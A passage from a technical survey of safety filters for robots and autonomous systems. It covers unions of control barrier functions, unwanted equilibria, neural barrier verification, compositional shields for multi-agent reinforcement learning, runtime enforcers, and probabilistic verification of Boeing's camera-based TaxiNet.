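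*Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026) replaces one complicated barrier function with several simple ones. The filter enforces one at a time and switches between them. To avoid switching rapidly back and forth, it leaves a barrier function only when a measure of its margin has dropped to a low threshold, and moves only to one whose measure is above a higher threshold. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5 and the measure can change by at most 2 per second, at least 0.2 seconds must pass between switches.

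They offer two ways to verify such a filter in advance. The faster one checks that each barrier function works everywhere in its own set, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of functions. The slower one checks that, at each state in the union of the sets, at least one function works. It may have to examine every combination of overlapping sets, up to 2^N − 1 combinations for N barrier functions, or 1,023 for ten. Both use sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

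For a robot avoiding a square obstacle, four linear barrier functions took 0.16 seconds to verify with the fast method and 48.95 seconds with the slow one. A single polynomial of degree four took 197.21 seconds and covered less of the safe area. In another test, with three circular sets, the slow method took 76 seconds when the sets overlapped little and 463 seconds when they overlapped more. The fast method took just over a second in both cases.

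The slow method can verify some safe sets that the fast one cannot. A vehicle that always moves forward at constant speed can't stay inside a circle forever, so the fast method rejects the circle. The slow method accepts the circle as part of a union if the vehicle can always leave it for another safe set in time. Jiang and Clark include actuator limits, but they assume that the equations of motion are polynomial and that commands affect the barrier functions directly. The second assumption does not hold for a robot that controls forces and has limits on its position.

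A requirement can also be that at least r of p conditions hold, for example that at least three of ten drones are always over an area. Listing every acceptable combination would give 968 cases. Ong and colleagues need only ten inequalities, because they sort the barrier functions by value and ensure that the third largest stays non-negative. Feasibility must still be checked separately, though this is easier for a group of drones because each has its own motors.

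*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to backup manoeuvres. The Guardrails system on the X-62 had one backup turn. SafeSpace allows several backup controllers, each able to bring the robot to a different safe region, and takes the union of the sets of states from which they succeed. The filter is a single quadratic program with one additional variable, which loosens the constraints of the sets that do not currently determine safety. The command changes continuously with the state, so the robot does not switch abruptly between backups.

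To prove this continuity, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues assume that wherever the sets overlap, some command satisfies the constraints of all the overlapping sets. The union is safe without this assumption, but their filter may not be able to use the union. The proof also assumes that a trajectory that is safe at each time step is safe in between. The calculation is larger than in the previous methods because the program has an inequality for every backup controller at every time step of its predicted trajectory. With four controllers and 100 time steps, that makes 404 inequalities per control cycle.

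In one simulation, a satellite near the asteroid Bennu had to avoid a debris field and stay within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre. Its thrusters could accelerate it by at most 0.25 millimetres per second squared. With one backup controller, the filter kept the satellite away from much of its intended orbit. With four, the satellite followed that orbit for a significant part of the mission while avoiding the debris and staying within the distance limit.

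### Safe but stuck

A filter that always finds a safe command can still stop a robot from doing its job. For example, a robot may be steering straight towards a goal 4 metres away while touching a round pillar, 1 metre in radius, centred on its path. The proposed command points directly into the pillar, so the filter removes the entire command and the robot stays where it is. If the robot had reached the pillar slightly to one side, part of the command would have pointed along the surface and carried the robot around it.

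In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse these unwanted resting points for filters with one barrier function and no actuator limits. The points lie only on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the main controller would produce. Changing the gain, or choosing another barrier function for the same safe set, does not remove them.

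The point behind the pillar is a saddle, so a small push in most directions frees the robot. Other resting points are stable and trap every robot that comes close. For a system with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that saddles always outnumber stable points by one, provided every resting point is one or the other. So at least one unwanted resting point exists, and if there are three, one is a trap. They also construct an irregularly shaped obstacle that creates a trap for any main controller, even though the controller would reach the goal without a filter. In another example, the resting points fill a line segment.

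A robot can also end up going round in circles. In two dimensions, a sufficiently high gain rules out such limit cycles, and every trajectory that stays bounded ends at the goal or at an unwanted resting point. In three dimensions, a high gain may not rule them out. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a spherical obstacle of radius 1, where the filtered system circles on the surface of the sphere indefinitely. With their numbers, the circle has a radius of about 0.92 and each lap takes 6.3 seconds. A short calculation shows that this cycle is unstable. A system that starts slightly to one side of it slides round the sphere and gets away, while one that starts on the other side slides to a stable resting point behind the sphere. The system is therefore unlikely to keep circling in practice, but it could get stuck at that resting point.

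Other variables may also grow without limit while the filter maintains h ≥ 0. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen even when the system would be stable without the filter. For example, a filter that takes into account only a two-wheeled balancing robot's distance from a wall might command wheel movements that make the robot fall over. Choi and colleagues give conditions under which everything stays bounded, and recommend that designers check them before adding a filter. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for some safe sets, no controller can prevent this growth in a linear system with fewer inputs than state variables.

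None of these failures makes h negative, so a monitor that checks only h raises no alarm. They can also affect other loops. For example, if a stuck robot's guidance loop accumulates past error, it will wind up as described earlier. An engineer could add a monitor for lack of progress, but its recovery function would also have to work with the filter.

Switching may help in some cases. In one simulation by Jiang and Clark, a filter that blended four barrier functions into one got stuck beside the square obstacle, as did a filter that sometimes enforced several of them at once. Their switching filter reached the goal from the same starting point. The counting result of Mestres and colleagues does not apply to the switching filter, because that filter follows one straight boundary at a time and its command depends on which boundary it is currently using.

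### Barrier functions that are neural networks

Engineers can write down a barrier function h for a wall or a round pillar, but finding one for a complicated machine is hard, so researchers train neural networks to represent it. The filter corrects the mistakes of a network that only proposes commands, but a mistake in a learned barrier function can make the filter accept a dangerous command. The learned barrier function therefore needs its own proof, and retraining the network invalidates that proof.

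The most exact methods apply to ReLU networks, whose neurons output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the state space into regions, and within each region h has the linear form h(x) = w·x + b. If the robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x), then h changes at the rate w·f(x). The safe set is invariant if this rate is never negative on the part of its boundary inside each region. This is difficult to verify because the boundary may cross very many regions, and h has a kink wherever two of them meet.

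*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) handled the points where the network is not differentiable by checking the intersections of regions as well as the regions themselves. *SEEV* (2024) reduced the work by training networks whose boundary crosses fewer regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proved that checking the intersections is unnecessary. Where ten regions meet, the older condition involves 1,023 combinations, while the new one involves at most ten regions. The 2025 method can also prove that a network is not a valid barrier function, whereas the 2023 method could only fail to confirm that it was.

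They tested 24 trained networks on four systems. The table shows some of the larger cases:

| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Valid barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96, 96 | 13 minutes | No |
| 3 | 96 | 8 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours | Yes |
| 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours | No |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | Yes |
| 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours | No |

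Seven of the 24 networks were not valid barrier functions, so the check is needed. The 2023 method confirmed five networks for the system with two variables and none for the other systems, and it ran out of memory on several of the largest. Even with the new method, the time needed rises steeply. With six variables, going from 16 neurons in two layers to 24 made the check about 90 times slower, and a standard model of a drone has twice as many state variables.

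Ren and colleagues also verify a system whose controller is already fixed, because f(x) contains no free command. This is a form of closed-loop verification, so their result applies only to that controller, while an ordinary safety filter works with any. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) allows a choice of commands. Its method calculates upper and lower bounds for the network over blocks of the state space, and subdivides the blocks where the bounds are inconclusive. It can handle much larger networks than methods based on general-purpose logic solvers. The tests used smooth tanh networks instead of ReLU ones.

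A robot with two learned barrier functions would also need a proof that they are compatible. Ren and colleagues check one network at a time, so two networks could both pass and still conflict, as the two-car requirements do. Each network is linear within each of its regions, so an engineer could in principle look for a command that satisfies both wherever a region of one overlaps a region of the other. But if each boundary crossed 1,000 regions, there could be up to a million pairs to check.

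## Learning agents that each carry their own shield

A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices. Researchers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses. Such an agent finds out that an action is bad by trying it, so the shield has to work during training as well as afterwards. When several agents share an environment, giving each its own shield takes much less computation than building one shield for all of them, but the separate shields may not be safe together.

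### Computing a shield

The calculation needs a finite model of the environment: its states, the actions available in each, and the states that could follow each action. It ignores probabilities and considers only which results are possible. Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that may follow state s under action a, and let W₀ be the set of all states that satisfy the safety requirement. The software repeats the step

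Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ}

until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning states, from which the agent can stay safe forever. They form the largest controlled invariant set inside the safe states. In each of them, the shield allows exactly those actions that can only lead to other winning states. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call this the most permissive shield, because no other shield allows an action that it forbids.

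For example, a vehicle approaches a stop line at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and then moves forward by the new speed. At speed 2 and distance 0, the vehicle has not crossed the line yet, but even braking takes it one cell past the line. The first round removes this state, along with speed 3 at distances 0 and 1. The second round removes speed 3 at distance 2, because braking from there leads to a state that the first round removed. The third round removes nothing. At speed 2 and distance 3, the resulting shield forbids accelerating and allows the other two actions.

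The safety proof, like the one for the Simplex architecture, is by induction and holds for any policy, including one that is untrained or still changing.

The difficulty is the size of the model. A vehicle with 100 positions and 4 speeds has 400 states. Two such vehicles have 160,000 joint states, and three have 64 million.

### Two vehicles at a junction

Two driverless vehicles reach a junction at the same time, and each can go or wait. The outcome is unsafe only if both go. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example with this structure.

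Suppose an engineer designs each vehicle's shield to allow any action that can be part of a safe outcome. The first vehicle's shield allows it to go, because that is safe if the second vehicle waits. The second vehicle's shield allows going for the same reason. If both go, they collide, although both shields work as designed. Brorholt and colleagues give a four-state example of the same mistake, counting a local state as safe when at least one matching joint state is safe. A sound local shield may count a local state as safe only when all matching joint states are safe.

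Under this stricter rule, each vehicle must always wait, so both are safe but neither ever crosses. A joint shield could allow all three safe combinations, but the vehicles would then have to coordinate their choices while driving.

If the vehicles also must not both wait, for example because they would block an ambulance, exactly one has to go. Each action is then unsafe if the other vehicle does the same, so the strict rule leaves both vehicles without any allowed action, even though two combinations are safe.

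The vehicles need an agreement, but they do not have to communicate on the road. If the second vehicle's shield always makes it wait at this junction, the first vehicle's shield can rely on that and let the first vehicle go.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues turn such agreements into an assume-guarantee rule for any number of agents:

1. The engineer numbers the agents and writes a guarantee for each, so that the guarantees together imply the safety requirement for the whole system.
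2. Software computes the first agent's shield without assuming anything about the other agents.
3. For each later agent, the software removes from the model all behaviour that the earlier guarantees rule out. It then computes a shield for that agent in the reduced model, using only the variables the agent can observe.
4. If every state leaves at least one joint action that all the shields allow, the shields together enforce all the guarantees.

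Each guarantee relies only on earlier ones, so the reasoning cannot be circular. The finished shields may forbid more than the guarantees require, but removing behaviour from a safe system cannot make it unsafe.

The main example is a line of cars in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the one in front without touching it. No shield for a middle car can guarantee this on its own. The car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, even if it measures the distance between them, and after a collision it comes to a standstill and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit the next car. The next car's shield can rely on this guarantee and provide the same one to the car in front of it, and so on up the line.

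Computing separate shields instead of a joint one saves a lot of time. With three cars, two of them controlled by agents, the calculation of a joint shield was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, a joint shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

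The rule also worked for a simulated chemical plant with ten storage units, where the units that supply consumers must never run empty. Each pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. One of these units has a single outside supplier and two pipes to a consumer, so in the worst case it gains 2.15 litres per second and loses 6.3. Its shield can guarantee its supply only under the assumption that the units before it do not run empty. With these assumptions, computing all the shields took less than a second.

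Shields can also break a circular dependence between learning agents. A car's experience depends on the car in front and, without shields, also on the car behind, which might hit it. Shields rule out that collision, so the cars can learn one after another, starting near the front, with each training behind cars whose policies are already final. The safety argument proceeds in the opposite order, from back to front.

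In the line of ten cars, this training reduced the average gap to about 29 metres, compared with 80 metres for shielded cars that chose at random. The best result without shields, from a standard learning method that penalised unsafe states, was about 19 metres. Those cars drove very close together and risked crashing, so the larger gap between the trained, shielded cars is partly due to their safety guarantee.

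Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and say that finding them is an art. Their rule also applies only when the agents have a suitable order, which some groups of agents lack.

### Guarantees that rest on each other

Two warehouse robots may each have to rely on the other to keep out of the way. It is tempting to write a contract for each and let each one's guarantee serve as the other's assumption. To see why this is invalid, suppose that two vehicles without any shields are alone at the junction, and consider these statements:

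- If the second vehicle is never in a collision, the first vehicle is never in a collision.
- If the first vehicle is never in a collision, the second vehicle is never in a collision.

Both statements are true, because any collision would involve both vehicles. But they only establish that the two guarantees hold together or fail together. A collision is still possible, since nothing stops both vehicles from going. The circular contracts in the first section were valid on the condition that some guarantee outlasts its assumption by a short time. That condition isn't met here, because both guarantees fail at the same instant.

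Adalat and colleagues deal with this by checking all the guarantees at once. They write each agent's obligation in a temporal logic for safety properties, which can express rules such as "always wait while the other vehicle is in the junction". Software turns each obligation into a small automaton that tracks whether the agent has broken it, and combines these automata with the model of the environment. It then removes states round by round, as for a single shield, but with a stricter test. It keeps a state only if no obligation is broken there and it can give every agent its own non-empty set of actions, such that every combination of choices from these sets leads to states that are also kept.

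At the junction, the software can allow the first vehicle to go or wait and the second only to wait. It cannot allow both vehicles both actions, because they would collide if both went. If several choices of sets of allowed actions pass the test, a fixed rule selects one, which in this example determines in advance which vehicle has the right of way.

The software certifies the obligations if they imply the overall requirement and the starting state survives. The soundness theorem follows by induction over time. From a surviving state, any actions the agents choose from their sets lead to another surviving state, so no agent ever breaks its obligation. The agents can rely on each other because the software has checked every combination of actions.

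Before training, the software searches many sets of obligations and keeps those it can certify. A second learning program then tries these and favours those that earn the agents the most reward. It may change the obligations only between episodes, the separate runs that make up the training, because if one vehicle gained the right of way mid-run before the other had lost it, both could go.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In one of them, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that cannot rely on the door-holders has to keep the runner out of the doorways, but the runner can pass once the door-holders are obliged to stay on their plates. In this task and two others, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the stated requirement. Where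 such shields existed, agents with certified obligations earned more reward than agents with ordinary shields, and their results approached those of a jointly controlled team. The software certified 390 of 4,097 candidate sets in a task where agents gather food together, and 22 of 12,001 in a version of the car task.

However, this method loses much of the computational advantage of separate shields, because it removes states from a model that combines the whole environment with all the automata. Five of the six tasks had only two learning agents, and the sixth had three. The car task had two controlled cars with speeds from 0 to 2, while Brorholt and colleagues handled nine cars with a much larger range of speeds. The theorem also assumes that the finite model is exact for the safety question. The agents can run without communication only if each can work out its permitted actions from what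 it has observed.

### Several shields for one agent

An agent may also need several shields if it cannot tell exactly where it is. Its shield must then track the belief support, which is the set of all states the agent might be in, and allow only actions that are safe from every one of them. After action a and observation z, the belief support B becomes

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and z is possible in s′}

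A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports. For an 8-by-8 grid, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) therefore divide the model into parts and compute a sub-shield for each. In one task, an agent crosses a grid with traps. Each move takes it one or two cells, and it can observe only whether it is in an ordinary cell, a trap or the exit. Each quarter of the grid has a sub-shield. If the agent might be in either of two quarters, it may take only actions that both sub-shields allow.

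Their theorem states that an agent restricted to this intersection never enters a trap, but not that the intersection always contains an action. If the agent could be in either of two cells, and the only safe move is left from one and right from the other, it has no permitted move. A single shield for the whole grid would keep the agent out of this situation, but each sub-shield covers only its own part. A sub-shield also treats a cell just across its border as a place where the agent stops, so it counts that cell as safe unless the cell is a trap. The agent may therefore enter a cell from which every move could lead to a trap.

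Carr and colleagues also tested agents that had to escape from a faster robot or intercept one. The table compares computing times for some of the tasks:

| Task | States in the whole model | Single shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Traps, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Over 100,000 seconds | 1,605 seconds |
| Escape, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds | 213 seconds |
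| Interception, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Over 100,000 seconds | 4,601 seconds |

They report an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. But the largest model whose full size they list is only about five times as large as the largest one for which they could compute a single shield.

Agents without a shield broke the safety requirement 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with sub-shields never broke it. During training, agents with sub-shields succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield. Both reached 95 per cent afterwards. Carr and colleagues chose manually how to divide each model.

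### Monitors that can hold back events

If doing nothing were always safe, there would always be a permitted action. Research on runtime enforcement for ordinary software often assumes that doing nothing is safe. An enforcement monitor, or enforcer, sits between a program and its surroundings and can hold back the program's outputs. *Runtime enforcement monitors* (Falcone, Mounier, Fernandez and colleagues, 2011) examines which properties such monitors can enforce and how to compose them. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version of the theory, in which an enforcer releases the longest initial part of the output that satisfies its property. It defines such enforcers for all regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton can check.

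Even these enforcers do not always work together. Suppose a program controls a valve, and one enforcer ensures that every opening is followed by a closing by holding back each "open" command until the matching "close" arrives. A second enforcer allows at most three commands in total. The program sends open, close, open, close. If the first enforcer acts first, it releases all four commands, and the second then blocks the last one, leaving the valve open. If the second acts first, it lets three commands through, and the first holds back the unmatched "open", so the valve opens and closes once, satisfying both rules.

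Pinisetty and colleagues prove that this kind of chain always works if the first enforcer's property is a safety property, such as the limit of three commands. Chains do not always work for regular properties, but one way of running two enforcers side by side works for all such properties. Both enforcers receive the same commands, and the system releases the sequence so far only when both would release all of it. With the valve, this happens once, after the second command. Releasing whichever output is shorter would not work, because after four commands the shorter output contains three, which leaves the valve open.

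Enforcers combine well because each can always stop releasing output. Withholding commands from a vehicle moving towards a junction, however, does not stop the vehicle. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, explain that systems that must keep reacting to their surroundings often cannot delay or suppress outputs, and that researchers developed shields to enforce safety in such systems without delays. They regard both shields and enforcers as limited to safety properties, except for enforcers that use knowledge of what the program can do next. For example, an enforcer can hold back an "open" until a "close" arrives, but it cannot make the program send the "close".

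### Errors in the model and the observations

A shield protects against any policy, but it can fail when an action has an outcome that its model omits. In the stop-line example, suppose that ice sometimes makes the brakes fail for one step and the model leaves this out. At speed 2 and distance 1, the vehicle brakes as the shield requires, fails to slow down and crosses the line. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may break the safety requirement if the model's possible transitions differ from the real ones.

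Adding the brake failure to the model makes the shield keep the vehicle parked, because the brakes could then fail at every step and the calculation removes every state in which the vehicle is moving. The calculation treats likely and extremely unlikely failures the same. If the engineer assumes that the brakes fail at most once during a stop, a vehicle at speed 2 needs a distance of 3 cells instead of 1, but someone has to justify that assumption. Adalat and colleagues leave obligations that involve probabilities to future work.

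A shield can fail when its observations are wrong, just as the Simplex monitor failed when the distance to the wall was misjudged. Belief supports can cover such errors only if the model lists every observation the sensor could produce in each state. Engineers do not normally have such a list for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images.

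## An aircraft steered by a camera and a neural network

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture, from which the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) require, for safety, that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the line and at an angle of no more than 35 degrees to it. An excursion is a violation of either requirement.

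The network supplies the measurement, as in the earlier example of the misjudged distance to a wall, so a monitor that relies on that measurement is only as reliable as the network.

### Why the network resists a contract

A contract for TaxiNet would guarantee something about its estimates, assuming that its input is a picture of a taxiway. But nobody can write down which pictures those are. An image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 colour values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits, and no formula defines which of them show a taxiway in every kind of weather and light.

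Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed contracts that cover only small regions around inputs with a known correct answer. A solver proves that the network gives this answer everywhere in the region, and a monitor starts a fail-safe action when an input falls outside all the proven regions. They tried the region proofs on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs each, and proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. For a camera network with 216,000 inputs, almost every new picture would probably fall outside the proven regions.

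The guarantee is as hard to write as the assumption, because the network's errors depend on where the aircraft is. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five strips and tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images. The network named the correct strip for 84 per cent of the images from the centre strip, but for only 36 per cent from the far right and 25 per cent from the far left. Mistakes are most dangerous in these outer strips. They attribute the lower accuracy there to the training images, which mostly showed an aircraft following the line. Errors can also persist, since poor light that spoils one picture will usually spoil the next.

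An engineer might instead try the small-gain theorem, which needs only a limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. One simple method multiplies the limits of the separate layers. TaxiNet has five convolutional and three dense layers before its output. If each could at most triple a change, the product would be 3⁸ = 6,561, and the rest of the loop would need a gain below 1/6,561, so the controller could hardly steer. The network's true sensitivity is probably much lower, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most, but tighter bounds are hard to compute for large networks. A passing cloud also changes nearly every pixel while the aircraft's position stays the same, so a limit based on pixel changes has to allow for large errors unrelated to movement.

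Training adjusts weights that the network uses for every picture, so retraining TaxiNet to work better at dusk may also change its estimates at noon. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google described this property of machine-learning systems as "changing anything changes everything". After retraining, engineers would need to recheck any contract they had checked for the old network.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

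Păsăreanu and colleagues count how often the network confuses one position or heading with another and use the resulting frequencies as probabilities, without trying to prove anything about individual images. For example, of the 7,035 test images in which the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, which gives a probability of 0.675 for a correct heading. The probabilities of wrongly classifying the heading as left or right are 0.304 and 0.021, respectively.

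The model replaces the camera and the network with a random draw from this table. This draw, the controller and a simple description of how the aircraft moves together form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of an excursion. The size of the table depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network, so a calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

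In the model, the errors affect the steering even when the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead. In that position, the controller holds it straight only 61 per cent of the time, turning it right 27 per cent of the time and left 12 per cent.

The researchers also added a runtime monitor that checks neuron values inside the network. Software had analysed a separate set of images and found patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the estimates were wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 of 5,554 images. When an image produces one of these patterns, the monitor rejects it and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

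This monitor rejected 17.9 per cent of the 11,108 test images. Rejecting them raised the share of correct positions from 62 to 66 per cent and the share of correct headings from 70 to 76 per cent. Over ten steps of the published model, starting from the centre line, the chance of leaving the taxiway is 7.9 per cent without the monitor and 4.6 per cent with it. The chance of turning too far falls from 9.6 to 4.5 per cent.

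In the model, this improvement rarely causes an abort, because the system aborts only after ten rejections in a row, which have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If it aborted at the first rejection instead, 86 per cent of runs would end within ten moves. But the model assumes that each picture is accepted or rejected independently, while a second picture taken from the same spot a moment later shows nearly the same scene in the same light. If every repeat were rejected whenever the first picture was, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 17.9 per cent.

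The probabilities in the table are also estimates from a finite set of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the chance of an excursion, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds confidence intervals into the table itself, so that with high probability the analysis does not understate the risk. Its case study is emergency braking in cars.

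### Finding out what any network would have to do

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same group, leaves the network out of the proof. It calculates the weakest assumption, which describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. A network is safe in this loop if and only if it meets this assumption.

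The basic example divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges. The aircraft starts in the centre strip, pointing straight ahead. Software first confirms that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct. It then allows arbitrary estimates and marks those that would lead to an excursion. A monitor on the real aircraft cannot observe the true position, so the software removes the position from the description. Instead, it tracks every state the aircraft might be in, much like the belief supports used in shielding. An estimate is acceptable only if it is safe for all of these states.

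The result is a small automaton that can run as a monitor on the network's output. At the start, it accepts any estimate. If that estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft moves into the right strip and points right. The monitor then accepts only the three estimates that make the controller turn left: "centre strip, pointing right", "right strip, pointing straight" and "right strip, pointing right". It aborts the run after any other estimate.

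A monitor that receives only the network's output can guarantee safety because, in this model, the starting point is known and each command has exactly one result. The automaton has seven states, one for each combination of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor computes the true position from the commands, so its guarantee holds even if every estimate is wrong. But a gust of wind or a slipping wheel would make the computed position wrong. If the model allowed for such disturbances, the monitor would have to cover more possible positions, and there might be no estimate acceptable for all of them.

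The monitor prevents excursions by aborting the runs in which they would have happened. The table compares the chances over ten moves in the two published models:

| Model | Monitor | Excursion | Aborted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strips | None | 17.5% | 0% |
| Five strips | Rejects suspect pictures | 9.1% | Almost 0% |
| Three strips | None | 49% | 0% |
| Three strips | Enforces the weakest assumption | 0% | 49% |

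The model with three strips is more pessimistic because two wrong moves, rather than three, can take the aircraft off the taxiway. In both models the network's error rates are too high for practical use. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the chance of an abort approaches 100 per cent as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

The monitor stays small on finer grids. With 101 strips, the software computed a monitor with 301 states in 82 seconds, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states. The monitor also remains valid after engineers retrain the network, because the calculation uses no information about the network. They would, however, have to measure the error table again and find new neuron patterns for the monitor that rejects pictures.

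The same calculation produces requirements for training and testing the network. If the aircraft really is in the right-hand strip and pointing right, any of the three estimates above is good enough, although only one is correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses such conditions to help decide what to require of the network.

### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the Boeing images by lighting and made a separate error table for each group. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones, a difference that a single table for all the images would not show.

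They also divided each run into segments of 20 steps with constant light. For every starting state, the software calculates the probability b of an excursion during the segment and a matrix A with the probabilities of ending the segment safely in each state. The probability of an excursion over two segments is then

b₁ + A₁b₂

which adds the excursions in the first segment to those in the second after a safe first segment. Engineers can combine the results for any sequence of bright and dark segments without analysing the whole run again.

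The table shows the worst-case results for two segments, if the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

| Light | Chance of an excursion |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row tests part of the independence assumption. It assumes that the light is bright or dark at random at every step, in the same proportions as the full image set, where the two accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of images were bright. If the light instead stayed the same throughout each run, with the same proportions of bright and dark runs, the average chance of an excursion would be about 33 per cent. The random model therefore gives nearly the right average, but it greatly overstates the risk on a bright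 day and understates it in the dark.

Within each segment, errors are still assumed to be independent from one step to the next. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes a similar assumption by drawing the environmental conditions afresh at each step. In the earlier model with five strips, the most likely way to leave the taxiway in three moves is to turn right, then twice fail to correct the heading. These errors have probabilities of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, so the probability of all three is 0.9 per cent if they are independent. If one lasting cause, such as glare, could produce all three, the probability could be as high as 17 per cent with the same individual error rates. Estimating the real figure would require sequences of images from actual runs, because a table of separate images does not record which errors occur together.

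Watson and colleagues also give a rule for limiting the chance of an excursion when the order of bright and dark segments is unknown. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's likely position limits the chance of an excursion in the next segment to ε, whatever the light, and holds again after every safe segment. Then the chance of an excursion in k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright segments alone, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6 per cent for ten segments. For any mixture of bright and dark segments, they needed ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 67 per cent for three segments. They caution against taking the high error probabilities literally because the models are very simplified.

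### Shields for uncertain positions

More recent work uses the network's error rates to restrict the aircraft's actions while it taxis. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that outputs a set of possible positions instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes the set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. In tests with a simulated wheeled robot instead of the aircraft, raising the probability reduced failures but enlarged the sets, so the robot was more often stuck with no permitted action.

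The 95 per cent guarantee holds only if the images used to set up the method come from the same distribution as those the robot later sees. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images from random positions, but the shield affects where the robot goes and therefore which images it sees. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the procedure, but leave this to future work.

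Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give each entry in the error table an upper and a lower limit. From these limits and the estimates so far, their shield calculates how likely the aircraft could be to be in each state. It allows an action only if, even in the worst case, the probability that the action is safe is at least a threshold β. They compared several shields in 200 simulated runs of 20 steps each, using for each shield the threshold that gave the fewest failures:

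| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All estimates, fixed error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All estimates, limits on the error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Carr and colleagues' belief-support shields blocked almost every run from the start. They treat an unlikely position the same as a likely one, and TaxiNet makes so many kinds of error that no action is safe for every possible position.

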